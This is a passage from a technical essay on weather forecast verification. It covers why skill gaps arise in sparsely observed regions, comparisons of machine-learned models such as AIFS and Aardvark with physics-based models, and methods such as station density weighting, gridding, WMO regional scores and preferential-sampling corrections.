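A steady error also costs far more skill where the weather varies little. If *r* is the correlation between forecasts and observations, *s*f and *s*o are their standard deviations, and *b* is the average error, then

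skill = r² − (r − sf/so)² − (b/so)²

The last term lowers the skill of forecasts that are too warm or too cold on average. An average error of 0.5 K reduces skill by 0.25 at the tropical station but by only 0.01 at the mid-latitude one. If the tropical forecast's RMSE of 0.9 K included such an error, removing it would raise the skill from 0.19 to 0.44. This correction is easy, but it requires a few years of local observations. The lack of a station can therefore make a local forecast worse even if the station's data would have had no effect on the global model.

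### Three causes of a gap

The most obvious cause is a poorer starting state. The analysis begins from a short forecast and corrects it with observations, so where observations are few, more of that forecast's errors remain, and they then grow. If errors doubled every two days, a region that started with twice the error would have a three-day forecast no better than a five-day forecast elsewhere. Winds also carry errors from sparsely observed areas into well-observed ones.

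Allen, Markou and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, measured how much each source of observations contributes to the starting state estimated by Aardvark, their machine-learned system that forecasts directly from observations. They removed one source at a time, retrained the part of the system that makes this estimate, and compared the result with ERA5. Removing all satellite data made every variable much worse. Stations, ships and balloons mattered most for conditions near the surface, but they also had a surprisingly large effect on the height of pressure surfaces. These are global averages, so they don't show how much another station would help in Chad, but they suggest that satellites make up for missing stations better a few kilometres up than at the ground.

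The influence of the starting state also fades with lead time. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* describes a version of Aardvark that makes 49 forecasts at once, with random changes to both the starting state and the forecast model. Changes to the starting state accounted for at least 13% of the variance among the forecasts on day one and at least 4% by day ten. A variant that separated the two sources more cleanly gave about 25% on day one, and in conventional physics-based systems the starting state is the main source of variance that early. The variance among Aardvark's forecasts is the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, which may differ from its measured error.

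Comparing the two hemispheres gives some idea of how far satellites can replace stations. Hannah Ritchie's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* (Our World in Data, 2024) reproduces ECMWF's record of forecasts of the height at which pressure falls to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up. In the 1980s these forecasts were clearly worse in the southern mid-latitudes than in the northern ones. The gap has since nearly closed, although the south still has far fewer stations. Both regions have broadly similar weather, so this is good evidence that forecasts of the large-scale flow can be accurate where stations are few. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground, to which stations contribute more.

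The second cause is that some weather is harder to predict. Mid-latitude weather consists largely of cyclones and anticyclones thousands of kilometres across. Keane (2025) explains in *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications* that the Earth's rotation gives these systems some stability over a few days, and that computer models can predict them usefully for a week or two. The convective storms that dominate the tropics are tens of kilometres across, develop within hours, and are mostly unpredictable in detail. Much of this difference would remain even with a perfect network of stations.

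Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma (2026), in *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?*, mapped predictability by taking the best of four models at each location and correlating its three-day forecasts with the daily weather that followed. They tested ECMWF's IFS and its machine-learned model, AIFS, along with the German model ICON and the American GEFS, on forecasts from September 2024 to November 2025. Correlations were highest for temperature and wind in the middle and high latitudes, and much lower for rain in the tropics. They compared the forecasts mainly with a Japanese reanalysis, but the ranking of the models by correlation held up against other references, including stations.

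Such a map gives a lower limit on predictability, because a better model might forecast more accurately. In the tropics, AIFS explained 232% more of the variance in daily rainfall than GEFS, or more than three times as much. Both models forecast the same rain and relied on broadly the same global observing network, so most of GEFS's shortfall must come from the forecasting system rather than from the unpredictability of tropical rain or a lack of stations. Better models may therefore improve forecasts of some weather that seems inherently hard to predict.

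The third cause lies in the observations used as the reference. If a station's errors are independent of the forecast's and average zero, the two add as squares:

measured MSE = true MSE + mean square error of the observations

Observation error here includes representativeness error as well as instrument faults. In the earlier example, an observation error of 1 K would raise the tropical forecast's measured RMSE from 0.9 to 1.35 K, but the mid-latitude forecast's only from 2 to 2.24 K. It would also increase the measured variance at both stations. Tropical skill would fall by half, from 0.19 to about 0.10, while mid-latitude skill would fall only from 0.84 to 0.81. The same observation error at both stations can therefore widen the gap in measured skill. In practice the errors are probably not the same, since many African weather services lack the means to maintain and calibrate their thermometers.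 No study of forecast accuracy appears to have measured how much this contributes to the gap.

Comparing errors at different lead times helps to separate the three causes. Noise in the observations adds the same amount to the squared error at every lead time, so it matters most on the first day, when the forecast's own error is small. A poor starting state also reduces accuracy most in the first few days. Weather that is harder to predict makes errors grow faster, so a gap in skill that starts small and then widens quickly suggests that the weather is the cause.

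### Rich and poor countries

In *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023) compared the accuracy of numerical models' temperature forecasts across countries with different incomes. They found that seven-day forecasts for high-income countries are more accurate, on average, than one-day forecasts for low-income ones. Forecasts have improved steadily since 1985, and fastest in the 1990s, but the gap has persisted. Linsenmeier and Shrader linked this gap to the shortage of reporting stations and balloon sites in poorer countries.

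A gap of six days does not necessarily mean that the errors are larger in degrees. With the variability in the earlier example, a seven-day mid-latitude forecast would have more skill than the tropical one as long as its RMSE stayed below 4.5 K, five times the tropical error. The finding is much easier to believe as a statement about skill than about degrees, because many low-income countries are in the tropics, where temperatures vary little from day to day.

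Low-income countries tend to have both fewer stations and more convective weather, so comparing countries by income cannot separate their effects on forecast accuracy. In 2023, Linsenmeier and Shrader wrote that remedying the differences in infrastructure "would help close the forecast accuracy gap". In a later version of *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, they attribute the gap both to differences in how predictable the weather is and to unequal observing networks, and say that better monitoring "could help reduce" it. The later wording is more plausible, because a new station can improve a forecast's starting state but cannot change how long thunderstorms last.

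The measured gap in accuracy between rich and poor countries also depends on the reference used for verification. Station data would tend to exaggerate the gap if instruments in poor countries are noisier. A reanalysis could hide part of it, because a reanalysis with few observations to correct it may share the forecast's errors.

Our World in Data brought a slightly weaker version of the finding to a wider audience, saying that week-ahead forecasts in rich countries can be more accurate than next-day forecasts in some poor ones. In a note, Ritchie asks how this can be true when ECMWF's forecasts have improved so quickly in both hemispheres, and answers that most countries need to develop their own, more detailed forecasts. Differences in those national forecasts may well add to the inequality people experience, and the later version of the study also finds that low-income countries appear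 to have less capacity to issue official local forecasts. But these differences cannot explain a gap in the output of numerical models. A simpler explanation is that ECMWF's charts cover forecasts of pressure patterns high above the mid-latitudes, which can improve a great deal without much change in the skill of temperature forecasts for Niger or Papua New Guinea.

### Where the machine-learned model gains most

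Other researchers have studied whether machine learning has improved forecasts for everyone. This is a narrower question, because a new model can improve forecasts equally everywhere without reducing an existing gap in accuracy.

*Whose weather is it?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2025) defines fairness in terms of these gains. It compares AIFS with the high-resolution version of the IFS at each point of a global grid, using ERA5 as the truth, and records where AIFS has the lower RMSE. Its first criterion is that the share of such points should be the same in high-income and low-income areas. AIFS would fail this criterion if it had the lower RMSE at 80% of the high-income points and 70% of the low-income ones.

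Latitude alone could explain a failure of this kind. The second criterion therefore requires that income not help predict where AIFS does better once other characteristics, such as latitude, longitude and elevation, are known. Olivetti and Messori tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds of an improvement. They included population density as well as income, and looked at temperature, wind, and extremes of heat, cold and wind.

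According to the *Whose weather is it?* poster, AIFS was better across most regions and groups, but it did not fully meet either criterion. On average it worked best in densely populated areas with high incomes. Olivetti and Messori argue that such differences often come from choices that developers made without considering fairness, including how they weight errors during training. Giving disadvantaged grid points more weight could correct a model if a region had too little weight in its training, but it would add no new information about the weather there.

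Masi and Balestriero's criterion requires equal RMSE in every group. Olivetti and Messori's criteria are quite different. AIFS could meet them by improving forecasts at 70% of points in every income group, even if tropical forecasts still had very little skill.

The work inspired a follow-up at ECMWF. Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025), in *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, compared the two models' temperature forecasts for the summer of 2025. For each grid point and lead time, they computed both models' RMSE over the season and counted the points where AIFS had the lower error. They then repeated the count with four masks, each of which keeps only one type of place:

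- land, where more than half of the grid box is land
- flat ground, where the model's surface is below 500 m
- high income, where the logarithm of yearly income per person is above nine, or roughly $8,100
- cities, where urban surfaces cover more than 5% of the grid box

Dividing the share of points AIFS won within a mask by the share it won over the whole domain gives a ratio. If AIFS won at 70% of all points and 77% of flat ones, the ratio for flat ground would be 1.1. A ratio below 1 means that its advantage was less widespread in that type of place than over the whole domain.

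AIFS had the lower error at more than half of the points in both hemispheres, and at roughly 60 to 80% in the north. Terrain had the clearest effect in the north, where AIFS did better over flat ground, especially at short lead times. In the south, the contrast between land and ocean mattered most. In the first days, AIFS had the lower error at a smaller share of points over land than over the whole domain, but this difference had mostly disappeared by day ten.

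The signals for income and cities were weaker and seemed to follow the results for land in general. In the north, the ratio for high-income areas was the lowest of the four and below 1. That appears to contradict the earlier finding that AIFS works best in rich areas, but the two studies made different comparisons. High-income areas are all on land, whereas the whole domain includes the ocean, and a simple mask does not adjust for this as a regression can. The earlier study also used several variables and a different reference. The evidence that AIFS works best in rich areas is still weak, and Ben Bouallègue and colleagues note that the income and city masks cover small parts of the globe and that more days of data would make the results more robust.

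The AIFS developers gave the model no information about income or cities. Differences in accuracy can still arise because, for instance, a model that does poorly along coasts will do poorly in coastal cities.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that station density could explain the result for flat ground, since more of the observations used in data assimilation may come from low-lying land. In December 2025 they planned to test this with a mask based on observation density. A serious rival explanation is that AIFS has a coarser grid than the IFS and so represents mountains less accurately. The same article names finer resolution as a priority for AIFS, which is weak over mountains. Both models also start from the same ECMWF analysis, so denser observations would help both. Density could therefore explain AIFS's larger advantage on flat ground only if AIFS gained more from the improved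 analysis, or if density affected the reference.

The second possibility is a concern because the reference was the IFS's own analysis, which may resemble an IFS forecast most closely where few observations correct it. This could explain some of AIFS's apparent weakness over high ground. The count also ignores the size of each difference, so a win by 0.01 K counts as much as a win by 1 K. A density mask would show where AIFS beats the IFS most often, but not whether either model is accurate there.

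### Four regions, scored at stations

Checking forecasts against station observations avoids using one model's analysis to judge another. Allen and colleagues scored Aardvark's forecasts for 2018 at stations around the world, and separately in the contiguous United States, Europe, West Africa and the Pacific. They chose the last two because many forecasting centres there have fewer resources.

For comparison, they used the IFS with a local correction. For each station, they took the forecast at the nearest grid point and adjusted it with a scale factor and a constant, both learned from observations between 2007 and 2017. This removes steady errors, such as the 0.5 K error in the earlier example. They scored the forecasts by mean absolute error, which averages the size of the errors without squaring them.

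*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* repeats the exercise with RMSE. It compares the average of the 49 forecasts made by one version of Aardvark with a single Aardvark forecast. The study used about 60 stations in West Africa and about 30 in the Pacific, and much denser networks in the other two regions. The table shows how the rankings changed.

| Region | Aardvark against corrected IFS, temperature | Aardvark against corrected IFS, wind | 49-forecast average against Aardvark, temperature | 49-forecast average against Aardvark, wind |
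|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About level | Worse | Error 2–12% lower | Error 13–18% lower |
| Europe | About level | Level to day 4, then better | Lower from day 3 | Up to 6% higher on days 1–3, lower from day 6 |
| West Africa | Better at all lead times | Generally better | Mostly indistinguishable | Error 8–16% lower |
| Pacific | Better at all lead times | Slightly worse | Up to 13% higher on days 2–4 | Up to 11% higher at most lead times to day 6 |

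Allen and colleagues found Aardvark competitive with the corrected IFS over all stations. For temperature, this held in the United States and Europe, but Aardvark was better throughout in West Africa and the Pacific. For wind, the IFS was better in the United States but generally worse than Aardvark in West Africa. The 49-forecast average was clearly better than Aardvark in the United States, but gave no clear gain for temperature in West Africa and did worse in the Pacific.

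The ranking of forecasts therefore varies among sparsely observed regions. In both comparisons, the ranking for wind in West Africa differs from that in the Pacific. Many Pacific stations are on small islands, where a cell of Aardvark's 1.5-degree grid, about 165 km wide near the equator, covers almost nothing but sea. West African stations pose different problems, and a score that combined the two regions because both have few stations would hide these differences.

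Unlike these rankings, another result from the second study shows whether forecasts are worse in absolute terms. The study estimates how much a user would save by acting on forecasts of unusually high temperatures, on a scale where 0 is no better than the local climatology and 1 is a perfect forecast. Each station's own records define what counts as unusual, which removes much of the difference between climates. For one-day forecasts, the value of the 49 forecasts peaked at about 0.7 over all stations and at 0.37 in West Africa. By day five, the peak in West Africa was 0.29, close to the day-ten peak of about 0.27 over all stations.

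This supports the view that forecasts have much less skill in at least one sparsely observed region, although all three causes could contribute. The large gap on the first day suggests that harder weather is not the only cause. A poor starting state, noisy observations and Aardvark's coarse grid would all have their greatest effect then. The estimate is also quite uncertain because it comes from only 60 stations.

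The single forecast did far worse in West Africa, where its value on day one was 0.06, compared with 0.47 over all stations. A set of forecasts gives probabilities, so users can choose how much risk to accept. The gain from this was largest where the single forecast's value was lowest.

Both studies tested forecasts at stations whose past records the systems had used in training. Aardvark learned local adjustments from these stations, as the corrected IFS did. Its success in West Africa is therefore encouraging for places that have a station with a long record, but it is much weaker evidence about the land between stations, where neither system could learn a correction from local observations.

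The Pacific result would barely affect a pooled score. Over all stations, the 49-forecast average had a significantly lower temperature error than Aardvark from day two onwards, but in the Pacific its error was significantly higher on days two to four. Aardvark uses temperatures from 8,719 stations. If the test used them all and errors were of similar size everywhere, the 30 Pacific stations would have about 0.3% of the weight, and an RMSE 13% higher there would raise the pooled RMSE by about 0.05%.

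## Weighting, gridding and splitting the existing stations

Thirty Pacific stations have about 0.3% of the weight in a pooled score because it counts every station equally. Verifiers can raise that share without installing new instruments by giving crowded stations less weight, putting the observations on an even grid before scoring, or scoring each region separately. These methods work much better for regions with a thin network than for regions with almost no stations.

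### Density weighting

Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2010), in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction*, introduced the rainfall score SEEPS, and with it a form of density weighting that researchers still use. For each station *k*, the formula adds up the stations nearby, counting distant ones for less:

density at k = Σ exp[ −(angle between k and l / 0.75°)² ]

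The sum runs over every station *l* in the score that day, including *k* itself. The angle is the one between the two stations as seen from the centre of the Earth, and 0.75° corresponds to 83 km on the ground. A station adds exactly 1 to its own density. A neighbour 83 km away adds 0.37, one 167 km away adds 0.02, and the formula leaves out any beyond 3°, or about 330 km. A station's weight is the reciprocal of its density, and the score for an area is the weighted mean:

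weight of k = 1 / density at k

area score = Σ (weight × station score) / Σ weight

Ten stations on one site, far from any others, each have a density of 10 and a weight of 0.1, so together they count as one station. Two stations 0.75° apart each have a density of 1.37 and a weight of about 0.73, so together they count as roughly one and a half stations. This is a sensible compromise because the two sites often, but not always, have the same weather.

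The results are less satisfactory for whole regions. The table assumes stations on a square grid over a million square kilometres, about the area of Egypt.

| Spacing | Stations | Density at each | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 400 | 8.74 | 0.11 | 46 |
| 100 km | 100 | 2.19 | 0.46 | 46 |
| 200 km | 25 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 25 |
| 500 km | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |

Weighting corrects almost perfectly for the difference between 50 km and 100 km station spacing, since the denser area has four times as many stations but about the same total weight. But an area with stations every 100 km has 25 times as many as one with stations every 500 km, and weighting only reduces this imbalance to about 11 to 1. Stations 500 km apart have no neighbours within range, so each already has the maximum weight. Even a country that exactly met GBON's 200 km standard would have only 54%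 as much weight per square kilometre as a densely observed one.

This can change which model scores better. In the earlier example with two models, model A had the lower error only if the dense region had more than 87% of the weight. With stations 100 km apart in the dense region and 500 km apart in the sparse one, weighting lowers the dense region's share from 96% to 92%, and A still has the lower error. With spacings of 50 and 200 km, the share falls from 94% to 65%, and B correctly has the lower error.

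Rodwell and colleagues set an upper limit on a station's weight to keep island and coastal stations from having undue influence. If each station were instead weighted by the area closer to it than to any other station, one on an island with its nearest neighbours 2,000 km away could represent 4 million square kilometres and count 400 times as much as a station in a 100 km grid. Under the density formula it counts only 2.2 times as much. Coastal stations also gain a little weight because they have no neighbours on the seaward side. In a very dense network, a station on a straight coast has up to twice the weight of one inland.

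Rodwell and colleagues chose 0.75° because it was the smallest angle that gave all parts of Europe roughly equal representation. A larger angle would suit sparser continents better, so no single angle suits both Belgium and the Sahel. At 3°, the imbalance between the 100 km and 500 km networks would almost disappear, but the formula would smooth out differences in station density over short distances. For example, if a city has 50 stations and a single rural station lies 200 km away, the rural station gets 46% of their combined weight at 0.75° but about 3% at 3°, because the larger angle groups it with the city's stations.

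The weighting also fails to balance the hemispheres. Rodwell and colleagues averaged over everything beyond 30° from the equator, using about 2,000 stations a day, and they acknowledge that weighting "is not sufficient to accord equal influence to the southern extratropical observations". The later study by Haiden and colleagues, with about 3,200 northern stations and 150 southern ones, shows why. Even if every southern station had the full weight of 1, the northern ones would have to average less than 0.05 each for the two to be equal. That would require northern stations to be packed about 32 km apart, which would squeeze all 3,200 of them into a third of Europe. (Equal influence would in any case be too much for a score that is meant to describe land, since the north has far more of it.)

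The method is better supported for tracking one forecasting system over time. Rodwell and colleagues also scored forecasts for 1995 to 2008 that ECMWF had rerun with a single version of its model. The weighted scores stayed almost constant, so they concluded that changes in the station network over those years had no major effect on the scores.

Because the sum includes only stations that reported, the weights change from day to day. If one of two stations 0.75° apart stops reporting, the other's weight rises from 0.73 to 1, which offsets part of the lost weight. Loveday and Hertneky therefore recalculate the weights at every time step when comparing rainfall forecasts at American airports and other automated stations.

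*SEEPS4ALL* (Ben-Bouallègue, Prieto-Nemesio and colleagues, 2026) applies the same weighting to a new open dataset of daily rainfall from 10,705 stations, 10,396 of them in Europe. The dataset includes climate statistics for 1991 to 2020 and observations for 2022 to 2024 for each station, so anyone can calculate SEEPS. In the paper's example, for summer 2024, AIFS scored better than the IFS at every lead time up to ten days. The weighting makes this result fairer for Europe as a whole because it stops countries that share data from very dense networks from dominating. It can't make the result global, because 97% of the stations are in or around Europe.

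Weights can only be applied to reports that a verifier can use, and Rodwell and colleagues made many more reports usable. Countries report rainfall over different periods, so many stations never send a total for the 24 hours a test requires, but a verifier can often calculate it from the totals they do send. Subtracting a six-hour total from a twelve-hour total that starts at the same time gives the rain in the second six hours, and four consecutive six-hour totals add up to a 24-hour total. An algorithm that did this for all reporting practices raised the number of 24-hour totals available worldwide from about 500 to about 4,000. SEEPS still needs about five years of records from a station to define its climate, so a new station can't contribute straight away.

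### Putting the observations on a grid

Another approach is to turn the station reports into a regular grid and score the forecast at every grid point. Equal areas then count equally, however many stations they contain. The simplest version averages the forecast errors of all stations within each grid box and then averages the boxes, leaving out empty ones. This is a form of density weighting that depends on where the box boundaries fall. Fifty stations in one box count as one, but two stations 10 km apart count as two if a boundary lies between them.

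A more ambitious version interpolates the observations themselves, so that even boxes without a station have a value. Oh, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Impact of observation network non-uniformity on precipitation forecast verification and skill scores*, did this for rain gauges in Korea. They scored a year of short-range forecasts both at the gauges and on the interpolated grid, using the Critical Success Index:

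CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The critical success index (CSI) is the equitable threat score without its correction for chance hits. It runs from 0 to 1 and leaves out the many occasions when no rain was forecast and none fell. For some rainfall thresholds, the CSI was about 50% higher on the grid than at the gauges.

Interpolation also changes the observations, so this is not purely a measure of the bias from uneven gauges. Suppose gauges stand every 20 km along a line, and the forecast has a value every 10 km. One gauge records 12 mm and its neighbours record nothing. The forecast has 12 mm at the grid point 10 km to the east and none anywhere else. With a threshold of 5 mm, scoring at the gauges gives one miss and no hits, so the CSI is 0. Interpolating between the gauges puts 6 mm at the points on either side of the wet gauge. Three points now exceed 5 mm, the forecast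 hits one of them, and the CSI rises to 0.33. The gauges are evenly spaced, so the increase comes from interpolation, which put rain at a point where there was no gauge.

If another gauge had stood where the forecast put the rain, the same mistake would have counted as a false alarm as well as a miss. Forecasters call this the double penalty. It most affects detailed models that predict realistic showers in slightly the wrong place, since a model that predicts no shower at all is penalised only once. Spreading the observed rain over a wider area reduces the penalty, and can also raise the CSI by making observed rain more common. A random forecast of rain at 10% of points has an expected CSI of 0.053 if rain falls at 10% of them, and 0.064 if it falls at 15%.

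Oh and colleagues name uneven density, the mismatch between points and grid boxes, and the double penalty as separate problems, but their comparison changes all three at once. Some arithmetic suggests that density was probably not the main cause of the rise in CSI from 0.30 to 0.45. If rain were equally common in two equal areas and one had nine times as many gauges, density alone could explain the rise only if the forecasts had a CSI of about 0.64 in the area with few gauges and 0.26 in the other. Forecast accuracy could vary that much between flat coasts and mountains, but it seems unlikely over an area as small as the Korean Peninsula. A cleaner test would be to weight the original gauge readings by density and measure the change in CSI.

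Loveday and Hertneky ran nearly the opposite experiment, using density weights throughout and varying how much displacement the score tolerated. They compared GraphCast, a machine-learned model with a quarter-degree grid, with HRRR, an American physics-based model with a 3 km grid, over 973 forecasts. They used the value at the grid point nearest each station, and also treated all the values in a neighbourhood around the station as equally likely forecasts. They then measured how well this spread of values matched the observation.

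For rain above each station's 99th percentile, GraphCast did better than HRRR at every lead time in comparisons at single grid points. When both models' values covered an area of about 21 by 27 km, HRRR did better at short lead times. The density weighting was the same in both comparisons, so tolerance for displaced rain alone reversed the ranking at those lead times. This matters for interpreting the Korean figure.

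Interpolation becomes riskier as gauges become scarcer. It fills gaps of perhaps tens of kilometres over Korea, but over the Amazon it would have to estimate most of the field, and the experiments by Willmott and colleagues showed how wrong interpolated rainfall could be. Satellites and radar provide rainfall grids that don't depend on interpolating between gauges. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which presents a machine-learned model from Google, compares the model's rainfall forecasts with a satellite product, an American radar product and rain gauges, because no single reference is perfect and they often disagree.

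### Separate scores for separate regions

Reporting a stratified score, with a separate figure for each region or type of place, avoids having to agree on weights at all. A weather service in Niger can look at the score for West Africa and ignore the rest. Anyone who does want a single number can combine the regions according to their share of the area:

area-weighted MSE = Σ (region's share of area × region's MSE)

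This removes the bias between regions but not within them. If all of a region's stations are in its coastal cities, its score measures forecast quality only in those cities. Verifiers can also split stations by terrain or land cover, as ECMWF did with its masks, but each split leaves fewer stations in each group.

National forecasting centres have exchanged regional scores for many years under WMO procedures. The current rules are in the *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System* (WMO, 2023, updated 2024), which defines nine standard areas for upper-air forecasts.

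| Area | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Northern extratropics | 20–90°N | All |
| Southern extratropics | 20–90°S | All |
| Tropics | 20°S–20°N | All |
| North America | 25–60°N | 145–50°W |
| Europe and North Africa | 25–70°N | 10°W–28°E |
| Asia | 25–65°N | 60–145°E |
| Australia and New Zealand | 10–55°S | 90–180°E |
| Northern polar region | 60–90°N | All |
| Southern polar region | 60–90°S | All |

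Sub-Saharan Africa and South America have no area of their own. Lagos is only in the tropics, a band that covers a third of the Earth's surface, and Buenos Aires shares the southern extratropics with Antarctica. The European area ends at 28°E and the Asian one starts at 60°E, so Moscow, Cairo and Tehran are in neither. WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012) already had the same nine areas.

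ECMWF, which coordinates the exchange for WMO, publishes the rules for averaging within these areas. When centres compare forecasts with analyses, they weight each grid point by the cosine of its latitude, because points on a latitude-longitude grid are closer together towards the poles, and a point at 60° represents half as much area as one at the equator. When they compare forecasts with weather balloons, they give every observation equal weight. The tropical score against balloons is therefore a pooled score on a smaller scale, with the most weight on the tropical countries that launch the most balloons.

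The rules for surface weather are much better suited to sparse regions. Centres calculate scores for temperature, wind and rain at each station and exchange those, leaving any averaging to the user. Each record in ECMWF's exchange format includes the station's position, elevation and number of observations. A user in Bolivia could pick out the Andean stations, or apply density weights with whatever angle suits the local network. In its manual, WMO also recommends scores for individual balloon stations and plans to phase out the exchange of area averages. It advises users who do average surface scores to choose areas with a fairly uniform climate, since the thresholds for rain and wind are the same everywhere.

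However, a station's scores count only if it supplies at least 90% of its data during the month, which puts sparse regions at a disadvantage. If a test uses one report a day, a station that misses four days out of thirty is excluded. Under the manual, centres should include as many stations as possible, but comparisons between models should use only the stations that all the centres have scored. A single centre can therefore remove a remote station from the comparison by leaving it out.

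These rules may soon change. WMO (2026) lists a task team that is reviewing the standard verification procedures, and the committee that oversees them met in July 2026 to prepare amendments to the manual for a November session.

### The cost of large weights

Giving a few stations large weights makes a score less biased but less certain. Suppose half of an area has 9,970 stations and the other half has 30. Model A's mean square error is 4 in the first half and 9 in the second, so the true average over the area is 6.5. Within each half, squared errors averaged over a season vary independently from station to station, with a standard deviation of 6.

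| | Expected result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| Both halves weighted equally | 6.5 | 0.55 |

The pooled score is very precise, and it is wrong by 2.5. The equally weighted score is right on average but nine times less certain. For independent errors, the loss of precision follows from the weights *w*:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is about 120, although there are 10,000 stations, because nearly all the uncertainty in the weighted score comes from the 30 stations in the sparse half. The weighted score is still far better than the pooled one, because its standard error of 0.55 is much smaller than the pooled score's bias of 2.5. With only one station in the sparse half, the standard error would be 3.0, and the weighted score would have a slightly larger root mean square error than the pooled score. With two stations, the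 standard error would be 2.1, and the weighted score would be slightly better.

In practice the trade-off is often more favourable than this. Stations in a dense network tend to share their errors, so they provide less information than 9,970 independent measurements would, and reducing their weight loses little of it. Rodwell and colleagues suggest that density weighting could even reduce the sampling uncertainty for this reason. Comparing two models also requires fewer stations than estimating one model's error, because much of the variation between stations affects both models alike.

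Faulty instruments are a bigger worry. If a broken thermometer gave one of the 30 stations a squared error of 100, the equally weighted score would rise by 1.5 and the pooled score by less than 0.01. Isolated stations are also the hardest to check against neighbours, so the largest weights go to the readings that verifiers can trust least. I think this is the best argument for a limit like the one Rodwell and colleagues chose, though theirs is severe. To correct fully for the difference between the 100 km and 500 km networks, each sparse station would have to count 25 times as much as a dense one, but their formula stops at 2.2 times.

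Standard confidence intervals don't reveal this problem because they keep the stations fixed and resample only the days. WMO's manual suggests resampling blocks of three days, and Haiden and colleagues used blocks of ten. An interval for a heavily weighted score should also reflect the chance that 30 other sites would have produced a different score. A verifier could estimate this by randomly drawing both days and stations, with the stations drawn within each region.

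### Places with no stations

Statisticians who make maps from scattered measurements have studied the same difficulty in detail. They distinguish clustered sampling, where measurements bunch together, from preferential sampling, where their locations depend on the quantity being measured. Clustering alone makes an average less precise, whereas preferential sampling biases it.

Hsiao and Waller (2025), in *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment*, describe the standard model. The expected number of measurements per unit of area is

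density = exp(a + b × S)

where *S* is how far the quantity at a given place lies above or below its overall average, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is zero, the locations have nothing to do with the quantity. Otherwise, if *S* follows a bell curve with variance σ², the average over the measurement sites differs from the average over the area by b × σ². Let the quantity be squared forecast error, with a standard deviation of 2 and *b* = −0.5. The station average is then too low by 2, the same as model A's bias in the earlier example. This doesn't require an extreme network. Places where the squared error is one standard deviation above average would still have 37% as many stations as average places.

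*On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics* (2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, standard methods applied to preferentially sampled data still correctly estimate how a quantity changes with factors such as elevation, and how similar it is at neighbouring places. The exception is the intercept, which sets the overall level. Data from an uneven network could therefore show quite accurately how forecast errors increase with height and still give the wrong average error, which is what a global score measures.

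Hsiao and Waller study a remedy much like density weighting. It weights each measurement in inverse proportion to the estimated density of measurements around it. They found it quick and often effective for making maps, but warn that the usual density estimate, a sum of smooth curves centred on the sites, has few theoretical guarantees and does not reliably approach the true density as data accumulate. Rodwell and colleagues' formula estimates density this way. Nobody chose the station sites at random, so a verifier has to infer each site's chance of selection from where the stations are, whereas the organisers of an opinion survey know each person's chance because they drew the sample.

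The survey method weights each response by 1 divided by the chance of selecting that person, so somebody with a 1% chance represents a hundred people. No weight can represent people who had no chance of being selected, unless some respondents happen to resemble them. The model above avoids this problem by assumption, since an exponential is never zero and every place has some chance of a station.

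Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, state formally that a weighted average of test errors is an unbiased estimate of the error over a whole region only if the tests include every kind of case that occurs there and the weights match how common each kind is. They tested this on artificial maps, each with 200 measurement sites that were placed randomly, clustered, or concentrated towards one side, where the noise was lower or higher than elsewhere. Ordinary testing could be badly biased, but weighting removed most of the bias as long as the tests covered the full range of conditions. For real maps of nitrogen dioxide in Germany, ordinary tests appeared to understate the maps' accuracy.

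Brenning and Suesse weight stations by the kind of place they are in rather than by location alone. If a quarter of a region is above 1,000 m but only 5% of its stations are, each high station gets a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5 and each low one 0.75/0.95 = 0.79. To match several characteristics at once, they use raking, which is more stable than estimating how common every combination is. But the weights could match a continent's share of high ground and its share of desert exactly even if there were no stations in high deserts.

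They also include the distance from each test site to the nearest observation used to build the map, because predictions usually get worse with distance. The tests of Aardvark did not account for this distance, since they used stations whose records the system had learned from. *WeatherNext 3* uses stations that the model did not see in training, which is a clear improvement, but a withheld station in Ohio may still have a dozen others nearby. Brenning and Suesse also withhold every site within a chosen distance of the test site. If that distance is large enough, the observations around a German test site could be as sparse as those in Chad. The test would then measure the effect of missing observations, but not how well the system forecasts a Sahelian dust storm, because the weather would still be Germany's.

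Every estimate for an area without stations therefore rests on the assumption that forecast errors there resemble those somewhere else. This may be reasonable for a gap in the Canadian prairies, where the land and weather are similar on all sides. The assumption is much weaker for the interior of the Congo basin if the nearest stations are in cities on its edge. For rain, SEEPS also leaves out very dry climates, and density weighting can't correct for that omission.

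Where no good comparison exists, a verifier can give a range instead of a single figure. Suppose a fifth of the land has no usable stations and the area-weighted mean square error over the rest is 6.5. If the mean square error in the unobserved fifth could plausibly be from 4 to 12, the value for all land is between 6.0 and 7.6, which gives an RMSE between 2.4 and 2.8 degrees. The verifier then can't rank two models over all land if their scores differ by a few hundredths of a degree, unless they assume that the models' errors in the unobserved fifth are nearly the same.

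## Scoring against analyses where there are no stations

A verifier who scores forecasts against an analysis can include the Congo basin and the Southern Ocean, and can give equal areas equal weight. But where observations are few, the analysis stays close to the short forecast that data assimilation started from, and other forecasts from the same model tend to have the same errors. Scoring those forecasts against the analysis then makes them look better than they are.

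### Errors that the forecast and the analysis share

Let *t* be the true temperature averaged over a grid box, *f* the forecast and *a* the analysis. The verifier wants to know the forecast error, *f* − *t*, but can calculate only

f − a = (f − t) − (a − t)

If both errors average zero, squaring this and averaging over many forecasts gives

measured MSE = forecast error variance + analysis error variance − 2 × covariance of the two errors

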